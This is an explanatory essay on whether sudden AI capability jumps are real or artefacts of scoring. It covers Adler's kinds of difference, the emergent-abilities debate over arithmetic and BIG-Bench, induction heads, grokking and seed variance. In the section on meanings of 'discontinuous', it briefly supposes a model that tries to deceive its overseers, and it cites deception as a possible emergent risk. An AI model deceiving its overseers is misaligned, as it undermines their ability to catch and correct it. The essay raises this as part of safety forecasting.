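# Differences of degree and of kind in forecasts of sudden AI progress

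## What separates a difference of degree from a difference of kind

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) often rest on a distinction between differences of degree and differences of kind. Two things differ in degree when they share a property and one has more of it, and in kind when one has a property that the other lacks. Much of the change in AI from one year to the next is of degree, as developers use more computing power and data and their systems make fewer errors. People disagree about whether such changes can add up to something new, such as an ability that no earlier system had or a system that pursues goals.

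Some say that differences of degree cannot add up to a difference of kind, so AI will not change abruptly or become an agent. Others expect a new kind of system and infer that it must arrive in a jump, meaning a level of performance well above what the previous trend predicted for that date or scale. Both camps assume that changes of degree are gradual, that changes of kind are sudden, and that one never turns into the other. These assumptions matter in debates over whether language models gain abilities suddenly, whether advanced AI will break with past trends, and whether ever larger text predictors could become agents.

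Neither inference holds as a general rule. Cooling water by one degree is a change of degree at any temperature, but at the freezing point it turns a liquid that flows into a solid that bears weight. Glass is a counterexample to the second inference. Molten glass thickens as it cools and goes from pourable to brittle with no sharp transition. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a physicist's survey of how large systems come to have properties that their parts lack, lists glasses among the materials that acquire new properties through a smooth crossover.

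Each inference needs a further premise to be valid. Anyone who says that more computing power cannot produce some ability has to add that no amount would be enough, because the ability depends on something that computing power does not supply. A practical forecast needs only the premise that the threshold is out of reach, but that is a claim about where the threshold is, not about a difference of kind. Anyone who says that a new kind of system must arrive in a jump has to add that the new property has no partial forms and that developers will cross the threshold in a single step.

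### Adler's two differences in kind

In his 1967 book *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes*, the American philosopher Mortimer Adler used finer terms than "degree" and "kind" to discuss an older dispute over whether humans differ from other animals in kind or, as Darwin held, only in degree. *Intellect* (Adler, 2020), a later text that a newsletter reprinted after his death, calls a difference in kind "superficial" if an underlying difference of degree causes it. In his example, we can walk on ice, swim in water and inhale steam, but all three consist of the same molecules and differ only in how those molecules move. A difference in kind is "radical" if no underlying difference of degree explains it.

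*Identity and "The Difference"* (Economos, 1968), a conference paper on Adler's book, puts the definition into symbols. Let P be a property that comes in degrees, such as molecular motion, let T be a critical threshold of P, and let Q be the new property, such as flowing. Then x and y differ superficially in kind when x has Q and y lacks it because P(x) ≥ T > P(y), where "because" means that reaching T is sufficient for Q. In a radical difference, reaching some level of P may be necessary for Q, but it is not sufficient.

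Adler's definition shows what a sceptic about scaling has to prove, but it also limits what the sceptic's opponents can conclude. If the difference between a text predictor and an agent is superficial in Adler's sense, then increasing some quantity far enough would turn a text predictor into an agent, but it does not follow that this quantity is computing power.

Adler thought that the human intellect was radically different in kind, and he admitted that this would make it the one breach in the continuity of nature. He hesitated to give any example from the physical world or from living things below the human level, since he expected that someone would find an underlying difference of degree. Economos objected that the notion of a radical difference is too loose. Read literally, it separates every object from every other, because no two occupy the same place at the same time. Restricting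 the relevant properties helps, but even the better examples then seem to depend on the choice of description. A single molecule, for instance, has no temperature mainly because physicists do not define temperature for single molecules. Economos also noted that Adler had said he would have to reexamine his premises if a robot could converse in ordinary language as plausibly as a person.

Boiling changes the density of water abruptly, but McKenzie points out that a liquid and a gas do not differ qualitatively. Water can go from liquid to vapour with every property changing smoothly if its pressure and temperature are raised far enough and then lowered along another route. Boiling is therefore an abrupt change that does not produce a new kind, the reverse of the case of glass. In Adler's example, ice is a safer illustration of a difference of kind than steam, because its molecules sit in a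 regular lattice that the liquid does not have.

### Quantity into quality

The idea that enough of one thing becomes another is older than Adler. In *Dialectics of Nature*, an unfinished manuscript from the 1870s and 1880s, Engels took from Hegel a "law of the transformation of quantity into quality": qualitative change occurs only through the addition or subtraction of matter or motion, at a point fixed for each case. His examples included freezing, boiling and the paraffins, a family of hydrocarbons in which each member has one more carbon atom and two more hydrogen atoms than the last. The lightest are gases, and he classed hexadecane, with sixteen carbons, as a solid. But his own chemistry presents a difficulty for the law, because the two forms of butane have the same atoms in the same numbers and differ in how the atoms are arranged, so quantity alone can't explain every qualitative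 difference. The law also doesn't specify where any threshold lies. Citing it can show that changes in quantity sometimes produce changes in kind, but not that making an AI model larger will turn it into an agent.

The physicist Philip Anderson made the better-known modern case in *More Is Different* (1972). He accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that one can start from those laws and work out how large systems behave. A series of molecules shows how behavior changes with size. Ammonia, a small pyramid-shaped molecule, turns itself inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, does so at a tenth of that rate. Phosphorus trifluoride should do so in theory, but nobody has observed it at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule of about 40 atoms keeps its left- or right-handed shape for good. Gradual increases in size therefore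 lead to molecules with a fixed handedness, which ammonia lacks.

Anderson's series also helps guard against the opposite error to the sceptic's, that of denying a distinction because its boundary is blurred. There is no exact weight at which molecules stop flipping, just as there is no exact minute at which day becomes night, yet noon and midnight still differ. Showing that AI systems have changed gradually therefore does not show that today's are like yesterday's in everything that matters.

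### What "more" means for a language model

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the model receives passages from an enormous body of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and the process repeats over trillions of tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, described the many techniques of modern AI as mostly harnessing what this one process produces.

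Success in pretraining is measured by the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that word after seeing the first three. A probability of 25% gives 1.39, 50% gives 0.69, and 100% gives zero. The average over all the tokens in a test text is the pretraining loss, which OpenAI reports as log-perplexity.

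Scaling means training models with more parameters, data or computing power. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and its result is usually the percentage of tasks solved. Loss and benchmark scores can move quite differently. Raschka stresses that log-perplexity measures prediction, not success at tasks, though he finds it striking how well it tracks performance in practice. In 2022, Wei and colleagues compared task performance across scales and defined an "emergent ability" as one absent in smaller models and present in larger ones.

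Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text. Developers then train it further, and much of the recent effort has gone into reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Pretraining judges the model's output against existing text, while reinforcement learning judges the results of what the model did, such as whether a program it wrote passes its tests. According to Raschka, pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it apply that knowledge. So "scaling cannot produce an agent" can mean at least two things, and it might be true of pretraining alone but false of pretraining followed by a great deal of reinforcement learning.

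### Three meanings of "discontinuous"

In mathematics, a discontinuity is a step from one value to another that skips every value in between. Jan Kulveit, in a forum post on continuity assumptions in AI safety, contrasts a true step with a curve that climbs very steeply but passes through every point on the way. From a distance the two look the same. He thinks much disagreement about AI risk comes from people expecting different ones, because a steep but continuous curve implies intermediate systems, such as a model that tries to deceive its overseers and does it badly. Developers could catch that model and learn from it, whereas a true step would give them no such warning. Kulveit concludes that continuity would probably allow more than one try, but not that it makes AI safe.

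Taken strictly, the mathematical sense does little to separate differences of degree from differences of kind. One reader replied to Kulveit that AI progress is always discrete, because nobody builds the models that would fall between one release and the next. GPT-2, for example, had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. This fits what Economos calls a merely apparent difference in kind, where the gap is wide and intermediate cases could exist but none are available.

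Whether a change looks sudden also depends on the horizontal axis. As water freezes, the share that is ice jumps from zero to 100% when plotted against temperature, but it rises gradually when plotted against the heat removed, because freezing a kilogram of water at 0 °C takes about as much cooling as bringing the liquid down from 80 °C to 0 °C. Kulveit makes the same point about the Go programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero, whose jump in playing strength looks much smaller when plotted against learning effort instead of calendar time.

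Forecasters more often mean a departure from trend, which can take two forms. A jump puts performance well above the old trend line at once. A trend break is a lasting change in the rate of progress, with or without a jump. OpenAI's pretraining loss is an example of a trend break without a jump. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the company's figures and finds that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. The two lines meet, so there was no jump, but each year at the new rate brings about as much improvement as seven years at the old one.

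The remaining sense is a surprise to forecasters, which depends on the forecasters as much as on the technology. People who live beside a lake expect it to freeze, even though the change is abrupt. But a smooth change can surprise everyone if it crosses a threshold that nobody was tracking. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote of GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, both released in late 2025, that models had become incrementally better in a way that crossed "an invisible capability line", beyond which many harder coding problems came within reach. This is one user's experience and not a measurement, but it exactly describes a superficial difference in kind.

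### Four questions for any claimed case

1. *Which quantity did people measure?* Few measures of AI ability have natural units. A forum essay, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, gives the example of someone whose chance of outscoring you on a maths test goes from 50% to 73% to 88%. A standard statistical model turns those figures into equal steps of 0, 1 and 2, but nothing guarantees that the person gained equal amounts of mathematical ability. A bend in such a curve may belong to the scale and not to the AI.

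2. *Does the change survive another measure?* The research group Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration on several measures. It found one at about the time when "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, appeared. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also reports a fourth index, built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, on which a single straight line fitted best. Epoch AI suggests that the benchmark allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Agreement between measures is not conclusive either. The essay on units warns that two indices can bend together because they share a flaw.

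3. *Did the mechanism change?* Ice and water contain the same molecules under the same laws, and freezing needs no new ingredient. The acceleration that Epoch AI found is harder to read, because developers changed several things within a few months: they used more reinforcement learning, they had models write out their reasoning, and they spent more computing power on each answer. A trend that bends under those conditions is weak evidence about what scaling the older method would have done.

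4. *Did anyone predict it?* Mendeleev described an undiscovered element from a gap in his table, including its approximate atomic weight, and a few years later chemists found gallium; Engels counted this as a triumph for the law of quantity and quality. Superconductivity went the other way. Physicists had every fundamental law they needed, Anderson recalls, for 30 years before they could explain it. Predictions have to come beforehand to count, since almost any change looks continuous once somebody has found the right variable to plot. A commenter on Kulveit's post raised exactly this worry: the event comes as a shock, and only then does it become clear what one should have been tracking.

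## Multi-digit arithmetic: sudden abilities or an effect of scoring

Adding three-digit numbers was among the first abilities that language models appeared to gain all at once. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) plotted their scores on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Scores stayed near zero while training compute grew by several orders of magnitude, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. LaMDA, a family of Google models, showed the same pattern, but its scores rose only at 68 billion parameters. On sums with four or five digits, only the largest GPT-3 model scored noticeably above zero.

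Taken at face value, these curves mean that increasing the models' scale abruptly produced a new ability. The rival explanation is that the models improved steadily and the scoring rule hid the improvement.

### The 137 abilities

Smaller models by definition lack an emergent ability, so performance stays at the level of random guessing up to some critical scale and then climbs well above it. Most of Wei and colleagues' examples used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved questions followed by a new one, and the model answers it without further training.

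Many of the examples came from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. Two of the authors sorted 210 of these tasks by hand. They judged 67 emergent, 58 smoothly improving and 45 flat (no model beat chance). The other 40 fitted none of these groups, in some cases because the data were too noisy. Arithmetic appeared in all three groups: "simple arithmetic" improved smoothly, "modified arithmetic" was emergent and "multistep arithmetic" stayed flat.

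Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* added 51 subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, along with seven individual tasks and 12 techniques that help only large models. One of these techniques, chain-of-thought prompting, gets a model to write out intermediate steps, and it made small models perform worse.

The critical scale for the same task varied between model families. PaLM, a later Google model family, beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks at 62 billion parameters, although larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models had failed them. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one possible reason.

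Failure at one scale also turned out to be poor evidence of a permanent limit. The largest GPT-3 could not beat chance on one version of Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause, and proposed a different design. PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's training compute, later beat chance without that change.

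Flat-then-rising curves alarmed forecasters because extending the flat part gives no warning of the rise. A dangerous ability might appear the same way arithmetic did, and Wei and colleagues listed inadvertent deception and the synthesis of harmful content among the possible emergent risks. Even a commentator who had long argued against the idea that AI will suddenly cross a threshold of general intelligence called the results strong evidence that language models often make surprising jumps, in a forum post that shares the paper's title. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the claims reached journalists and members of the US Congress, often amid confusion about what "emergent" meant.

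### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that many of the jumps came from the researchers' choice of metric. Their argument starts from the loss, which tends to fall smoothly as models grow. Suppose that a model with N parameters has a loss per token of

L(N) = (N/c)^α, with c > 0 and α < 0.

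Undoing the logarithm in the loss gives the probability of the correct token,

p(N) = exp(−L(N)),

which rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that an answer has n tokens and that the scoring rule accepts only a perfect answer. If errors in different tokens are independent, the chance of a correct answer is p^n.

For a five-digit answer, with each digit treated as one token, the numbers are as follows.

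| Chance that each digit is right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance that all five are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3.5 | 0.2% |
| 0.50 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.70 | 1.5 | 17% |
| 0.90 | 0.5 | 59% |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 95% |

As per-digit accuracy rises, the number of wrong digits falls in proportion, while the share of perfect answers barely changes at first and then rises sharply. Small tests make the early improvement even harder to see. A model that gets each digit right 30% of the time would average about one perfect answer in 400 questions, so on a 100-question test it would usually score zero and seem to have no ability.

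The formula p^5 holds only if errors in different digits are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues say that this is false, but defend it as an approximation that gives curves like the published ones. A forgotten carry, for example, can spoil more than one digit. The assumption matters a good deal. At 0.90 per digit, a model whose errors always came together would get 90% of whole answers right, and strict scoring would not sharpen the curve. If no answer ever contained more than one error, the figure would be 50%. So the formula shows how scoring could create a jump, but it can't be used to measure how much of a particular jump came from scoring.

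The scoring explanation also does not explain why p improves. Raising p from 0.50 to 0.90 cuts the loss on each digit from 0.69 to 0.11, which is a large gain in its own right. Strict scoring can exaggerate that gain but cannot cause it. Wei and colleagues had already argued similarly that all-or-nothing marking of final answers to multi-step problems does not explain why accuracy on the intermediate steps rises above chance.

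### The tests on arithmetic, BIG-Bench and vision

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the four GPT-3-family models then available through OpenAI's API, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. The researchers scored the same outputs in two ways. Accuracy, which counts an answer as correct only if all of it is right, rose abruptly with model size on four- and five-digit answers. Token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to reach the right answer, fell smoothly as model size increased.

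When the researchers generated more test questions, every model scored above chance even on strict accuracy, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers grew longer, as p^n predicts. This is good evidence that the smaller models already had some of the skill. It is weaker evidence that the skill grew smoothly with scale, because four models are too few to establish much about the shape of the curve, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next.

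Other model families were private, so the researchers turned to published BIG-Bench results. They reasoned that a real jump should appear under any reasonable metric, while an artefact should appear only under some. They looked for possible jumps using a score that divides the total change in performance across model sizes by the typical change between neighbouring sizes. The score is high when most of the change comes in one step. At most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. In Wei's hand-labelled list, exact string match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model gives its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise.

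The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench tasks were scored with those two metrics. If most were, most emergent cases would fall under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this objection by noting that BIG-Bench often applies several metrics to one task, and that the other metrics showed no jump. They also rescored multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA had seemed to jump, and found that the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which for a two-option question is the squared difference between 1 and the probability given to the right answer.

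Chance could account for some of the remaining cases. About 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families give some 88,000 curves (the paper puts the total at about a million), and a few would look like jumps even if nothing unusual had happened.

The last set of experiments used image models, for which the researchers knew of no reports of sudden abilities. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. Then they scored the same networks by the share of images reconstructed with an error below a fixed cutoff. With a suitable cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Other networks classified handwritten characters, and their accuracy on single images rose gradually. When success required classifying every image in a short sequence correctly, the ability again seemed to appear suddenly. These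 experiments prove that the choice of metric is enough to produce a jump, but they cannot show that it produced any particular jump in a language model.

### Smooth for whom?

Some readers drew the sweeping conclusion that major developments in AI will be foreseeable. *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, has a section headed "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". A letter in a newsletter, *Why Science Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, cited the research and predicted that people would see any such behavior coming well in advance.

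Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that nothing in their paper should be taken to mean that large language models cannot have emergent abilities. They claimed only that some of the reported ones appear to be mirages. They could not query several of the models in question, including PaLM. They also allowed that the best metric may depend on what people want, and that human judgment might have thresholds.

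Wei's reply, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, is based on that last concession. Someone who asks a model for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but partial credit for it would be arbitrary and wouldn't help test whether the model can add. The same holds for the five-digit sums in the table. At 0.50 accuracy per digit, 97 answers in 100 are wrong and the model is useless as a calculator, while at 0.99 it is right 95 times in 100. Both curves are accurate, but the steeper one, for whole answers, shows how useful the model is to someone who needs correct sums. In Adler's terms this is a superficial difference in kind, with per-digit accuracy as the underlying quantity.

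Strict scoring is not right for every purpose. Someone checking whether a bill is roughly correct can use an answer with a wrong last digit. Whether an ability arrives gradually therefore depends partly on how much error is acceptable for a given use.

The two sides also meant different things by "emergent". Wei and colleagues asked whether smaller models lacked the ability, while Schaeffer and colleagues asked whether it appeared sharply and unpredictably. McKenzie defines emergence by novelty and says nobody has established whether it also requires discontinuity or unpredictability. On that view, an ability could emerge along a smooth curve. The above-chance scores of the smaller GPT-3 models are a more direct problem for Wei's definition, because they suggest that the ability was weak in those models rather than absent.

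Some of the jumps are harder to attribute to scoring. Wei and colleagues had rescored three tasks with metrics that give partial credit, and the sharp rise remained. Schaeffer and colleagues argue in an appendix that two of these metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, can themselves create sharp rises. BLEU, for instance, compares runs of up to four words and can give zero when no four-word run matches, even if many shorter ones do.

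Wei's better example is a task that requires converting the International Phonetic Alphabet into ordinary spelling. On this task the loss, a continuous measure, changes slope sharply at the scale where the score starts to rise quickly. The LaMDA rescoring covered multiple-choice tasks, so it does not cover this case. Wei also points to tasks on which models get worse over several sizes before they improve. The formula p^n cannot produce that pattern, because it always rises when p does. A later study, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), accepts the criticism of thresholded metrics but still reports abrupt changes that occur together in several continuous measures.

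### Smooth afterwards is not predicted beforehand

For a forecaster, the shape of the curve matters less than whether it could have been predicted in advance. Schaeffer and colleagues predicted the general shape of the curves before running their tests, but they did not predict the score of an untested model. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the paper does not explain which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when. "So in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable," Li said.

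Wei and colleagues had themselves found that, on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, the loss improved even while the smaller models' scores stayed near chance. But this did not let them predict the scale at which the scores would rise. In his reply, Wei agreed that a smooth substitute metric would be very significant if it could predict the strict one, but said he had seen no substantial evidence that it could.

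Three of the people who had called emergence a mirage later helped to explain why such predictions are difficult. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied five model families on widely used multiple-choice tests. They followed the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a score:

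1. The model assigns a probability to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written.
2. The scorer discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1.
3. The scorer marks the question correct if the right option has the highest probability.

At each stage, the researchers measured how closely the result for each question tracked training compute. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions at the first stage, but for only 40% after the second. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

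The wrong options make multiple-choice scores hard to predict. Suppose that a model gives the correct answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4. If the other three options get 0.2 each, the model is right. If one of them gets 0.5, it is wrong. Predicting the score therefore requires forecasting the probability of every option, and larger models often raise the probability of both right and wrong options. The fluctuations do not cancel out over many questions, because a shift in probability between two wrong options changes the result only when one of them is close to overtaking the correct answer.

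The Brier score, which had removed LaMDA's jumps in 2023, did not restore the relationship. It is continuous, but it still depends on the wrong options and does not recover the information lost at the second stage. A metric can therefore give a smoother curve without improving the forecast. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend to every wrong option on every question, but leave open whether anyone could extrapolate such trends accurately. They also cite a claim by Du and colleagues that abilities become predictable only after pretraining loss falls below a threshold.

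### What would settle a case

Wei describes a test that both sides could accept. Researchers would use the loss and accuracy of several small models to predict the loss of a large model, then convert that prediction into a score on the strict metric. The predicted score counts as a forecast only if they choose the continuous metric and the conversion method before seeing the large model's results.

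For five-digit addition, forecasters would measure how often small models get each digit right and how often errors occur together, because the errors may not be independent. They would extend those trends to the larger model, calculate its expected share of perfect answers and publish a predicted range. If the result fell within that range, and if this kept happening on tasks that nobody had chosen for their predictability, then for planning purposes the jump was an effect of scoring. If per-digit accuracy departed from the fitted trend, the scoring rule would not explain the jump.

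The test has to be large. A model with 0.30 accuracy per digit would get about 24 of 10,000 questions right, which is enough to fit a trend, but it would usually get none right out of 100. Schaeffer and colleagues also recommend large tests to anyone who prefers strict metrics. The researchers should vary the questions and the prompts too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that pooling easy and hard questions can create an apparent threshold, and recommends comparing results with and without solved examples in the prompt.

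Even a good forecast might give only an average across training runs. Some small networks that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes a training run's random choices, end up in two separate groups, one with the ability and one without it. These forecasts also don't cover abilities that nobody has thought to measure. Wei points out that researchers have not tested language models on every possible task, so they do not know all the abilities that have already emerged.

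## Small networks trained many times: sudden change inside the model

A strict scoring rule can make steady improvement look like a jump, but some jumps may reflect an abrupt change in the network itself. To look for such changes, researchers save copies of a network at many points during training and compare their inner workings, or they train the same network many times from different random seeds and compare the results. A change can be sudden over training time but gradual over model size. Each model that gains an ability could do so in one short burst of training, while the share of models that gain it rises slowly with model size.

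### Induction heads

Most language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies induction heads, which continue repeated text. If B followed A earlier in a passage, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B when A appears again. A helper head in an earlier layer first labels each token with the one before it. The induction head then finds the token labelled "A", which is B, and raises B's probability. Together, the two heads form a circuit, a group of components that jointly carry out a computation.

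Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model benefits from context by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. Early in training the difference was under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). It rose to roughly 0.4 nats between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens and stayed there for the rest of training. Induction heads formed in the same window. Afterwards, models were better at completing "Dursleys" in the opening of a Harry Potter novel, where the name had already appeared, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

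Loss gives partial credit, so strict scoring can't explain this rise, and several experiments link it to the circuit. Ordinary one-layer models, which cannot chain two heads together, never made the gain. When Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that a head could combine each token with its predecessor within a single layer, one-layer models made the gain and deeper models made it sooner. In small models built only from attention layers, removing the induction heads removed almost all the benefit from context. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a minimal network by 19 quantities and finds that three of them, which together make an induction head, drive the drop in loss. For large models, Olsson and colleagues' evidence was mainly that induction heads formed at about the same time as the gain, based on about 15 saved copies per run.

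The change is sudden only relative to the whole run. The window covers 1–2% of a large model's training, but in that time the model reads as much text as in all its earlier training. Parts of the circuit may also grow slowly. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) ties a sudden fall in loss to the formation of induction circuits. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, reports that many heads in that work became induction-like gradually and that the sharp change came from their combined effect.

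### Modular addition and grokking

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) give a clearer example of gradual growth behind a sudden result in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers as on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon answered all of those correctly, but it failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100%. This delayed shift from memorising to generalising is called grokking.

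Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds. It turns each number into a rotation around a circle, combines the two rotations and reads off the answer, using five frequencies. When the researchers deleted almost everything except those five frequencies from the network's output, its loss fell by 70%. Deleting any one of the five made the loss much higher.

Knowing the method, they could track its growth with two internal measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five frequencies remain. Excluded loss is its loss on the training pairs after the researchers delete those five, and it rises as the network comes to depend on them. The measures divided training into three phases:

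1. Up to pass 1,400, the network memorised the training pairs.
2. From pass 1,400 to 9,400, the rotation circuit grew, while ordinary loss on both seen and unseen pairs stayed flat.
3. From pass 9,400 to 14,000, the network shed its memorised answers under weight decay, a pressure towards smaller parameters. The loss on unseen pairs suddenly dropped.

So the leap came after the circuit had formed. The loss on unseen pairs also fell suddenly, so the leap was not just an effect of counting only perfect answers. In Adler's terms the difference is superficial, because a steadily growing circuit explains how the network can add pairs it has never seen.

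But the two measures could not have been used to forecast the change. The researchers needed the finished network to know which five frequencies to look for, and they wrote that they had no way to predict when the change would happen. Their setting is also unusual. The network grokked only with weight decay or similar regularization, and the delay disappeared with enough training data.

Change can be more gradual in ordinary pretraining, which uses far more varied text. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that internal representations of numbers grew smoothly from the start of language pretraining. In the paper's experiments with transformers trained directly on addition, performance on nine-digit sums also improved smoothly. On three-digit sums, with one common training algorithm, a network started from one seed improved suddenly after about 1.5 to 2 billion tokens, while a network started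 from another seed never learned to generalise.

### The same model, hundreds of times

Curves of performance against model size are usually based on one training run per size, so they cannot show how much performance depends on the random seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on counting, with 250 seeds per size, and on addition, with 200 seeds per size. They trained the counting networks to write out every number between two given numbers, in sequences of up to 30 numbers, and tested them on sequences of 60. They trained the addition networks on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. These tests show whether a network has learned a procedure that works beyond the lengths it was trained on.

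At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that did well and one that failed almost completely. Zhao and colleagues could therefore pick one seed whose curve rose steadily with size and another whose curve jumped, although both came from the same data and settings. The same seed number produces unrelated starting points in networks of different sizes, so each curve is effectively a series of separate draws.

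A gradual change in the odds of success can produce a jump. Suppose a successful run scores 90%, a failed run scores 5%, and success becomes more likely as networks get larger.

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that succeed | 30% | 45% | 60% |
| Average score | 30.5% | 43.3% | 56% |
| Most common score | 5% | 5% | 90% |

The average rises by about 13 points at each step, while the most common score does not change at first and then jumps by 85 points. Someone who trains only one model of each size has a 42% chance of seeing a single upward jump and a 35% chance of seeing a larger model fail where a smaller one succeeded. In the remaining cases, the three models all succeed or all fail, and the curve looks flat.

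Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in the addition networks. The most common accuracy rose sharply at a certain size. The average accuracy across all runs, the share of runs above 20% accuracy, and the average accuracy of those runs all rose more gradually, apart from a larger change between two and three layers.

On the counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose again as networks became wider. It fell because the chance of a run succeeding dropped for a while, even though the successful runs kept getting better throughout. Zhao and colleagues compare this with the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse. On most of the winning tasks, performance improved again in even larger models.

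### Two clusters without a strict score

Counting an answer as correct only if every digit is right could create the clusters, because small differences in accuracy per digit become large ones over 40 digits. If errors are independent, a model with 95% accuracy per digit gets only 13% of answers entirely right, while one with 99% gets 67%. To check this, Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the worst token in each answer and averaged it over answers. The clusters remained under this measure, which has no cutoff.

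Zhao and colleagues defend their choice of the worst token by arguing that errors are rare, so an average over all tokens would hide them. Their experiments with larger models use ordinary loss, so they don't depend on this choice.

Training large language models from scratch hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers took two existing models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. They did this with 80 different resets for each mixture.

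With 5% exam questions in the mixture, most runs of the smaller model scored near zero. At 10%, they split into one cluster scoring near zero and another scoring 25% or higher. Above 20%, every run scored around 25% or better. The larger model consistently reached that level with only 10%, so adding parameters had a similar effect to adding data.

Guessing on questions with four options gives an average score of 25%. Zhao and colleagues explain that the low cluster had failed to learn the answer format, and that only runs above 25% had combined the format with some recovered knowledge. The results are therefore good evidence of a sudden split in whether models can answer multiple-choice questions at all, but much weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning.

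The split also appeared in the loss on the exam questions. For the smaller model at 10%, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that these losses had a single peak (p < 0.001). But in runs of the same kind, the general training loss had one smooth peak across 80 seeds. Two runs with nearly the same overall loss can therefore differ in whether they have a particular ability.

In a grammar experiment, results were more divided among larger networks. The task was to turn a statement such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question. English moves the main auxiliary verb, here "does", but the training questions also fitted a simpler rule of moving whichever auxiliary comes first. On sentences that separate the two rules, networks with three layers clustered around 70% accuracy. With six layers, most of the 80 runs reached 100% and some scored 0%, because the larger networks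 applied a rule consistently even when it was the wrong one.

### The smallest model that can succeed

Zhao and colleagues distinguish the size at which most runs succeed from the smallest size at which any do. On addition, highly successful runs first appeared at three layers in the experiments that varied depth, and at two attention heads per layer in those that varied width. The most common result jumped only at larger sizes. If one run in ten succeeds at some size, a researcher who trains only one model of that size will conclude nine times out of ten that it is too small. If 200 runs all fail, the true success rate is probably below about 1.5%.

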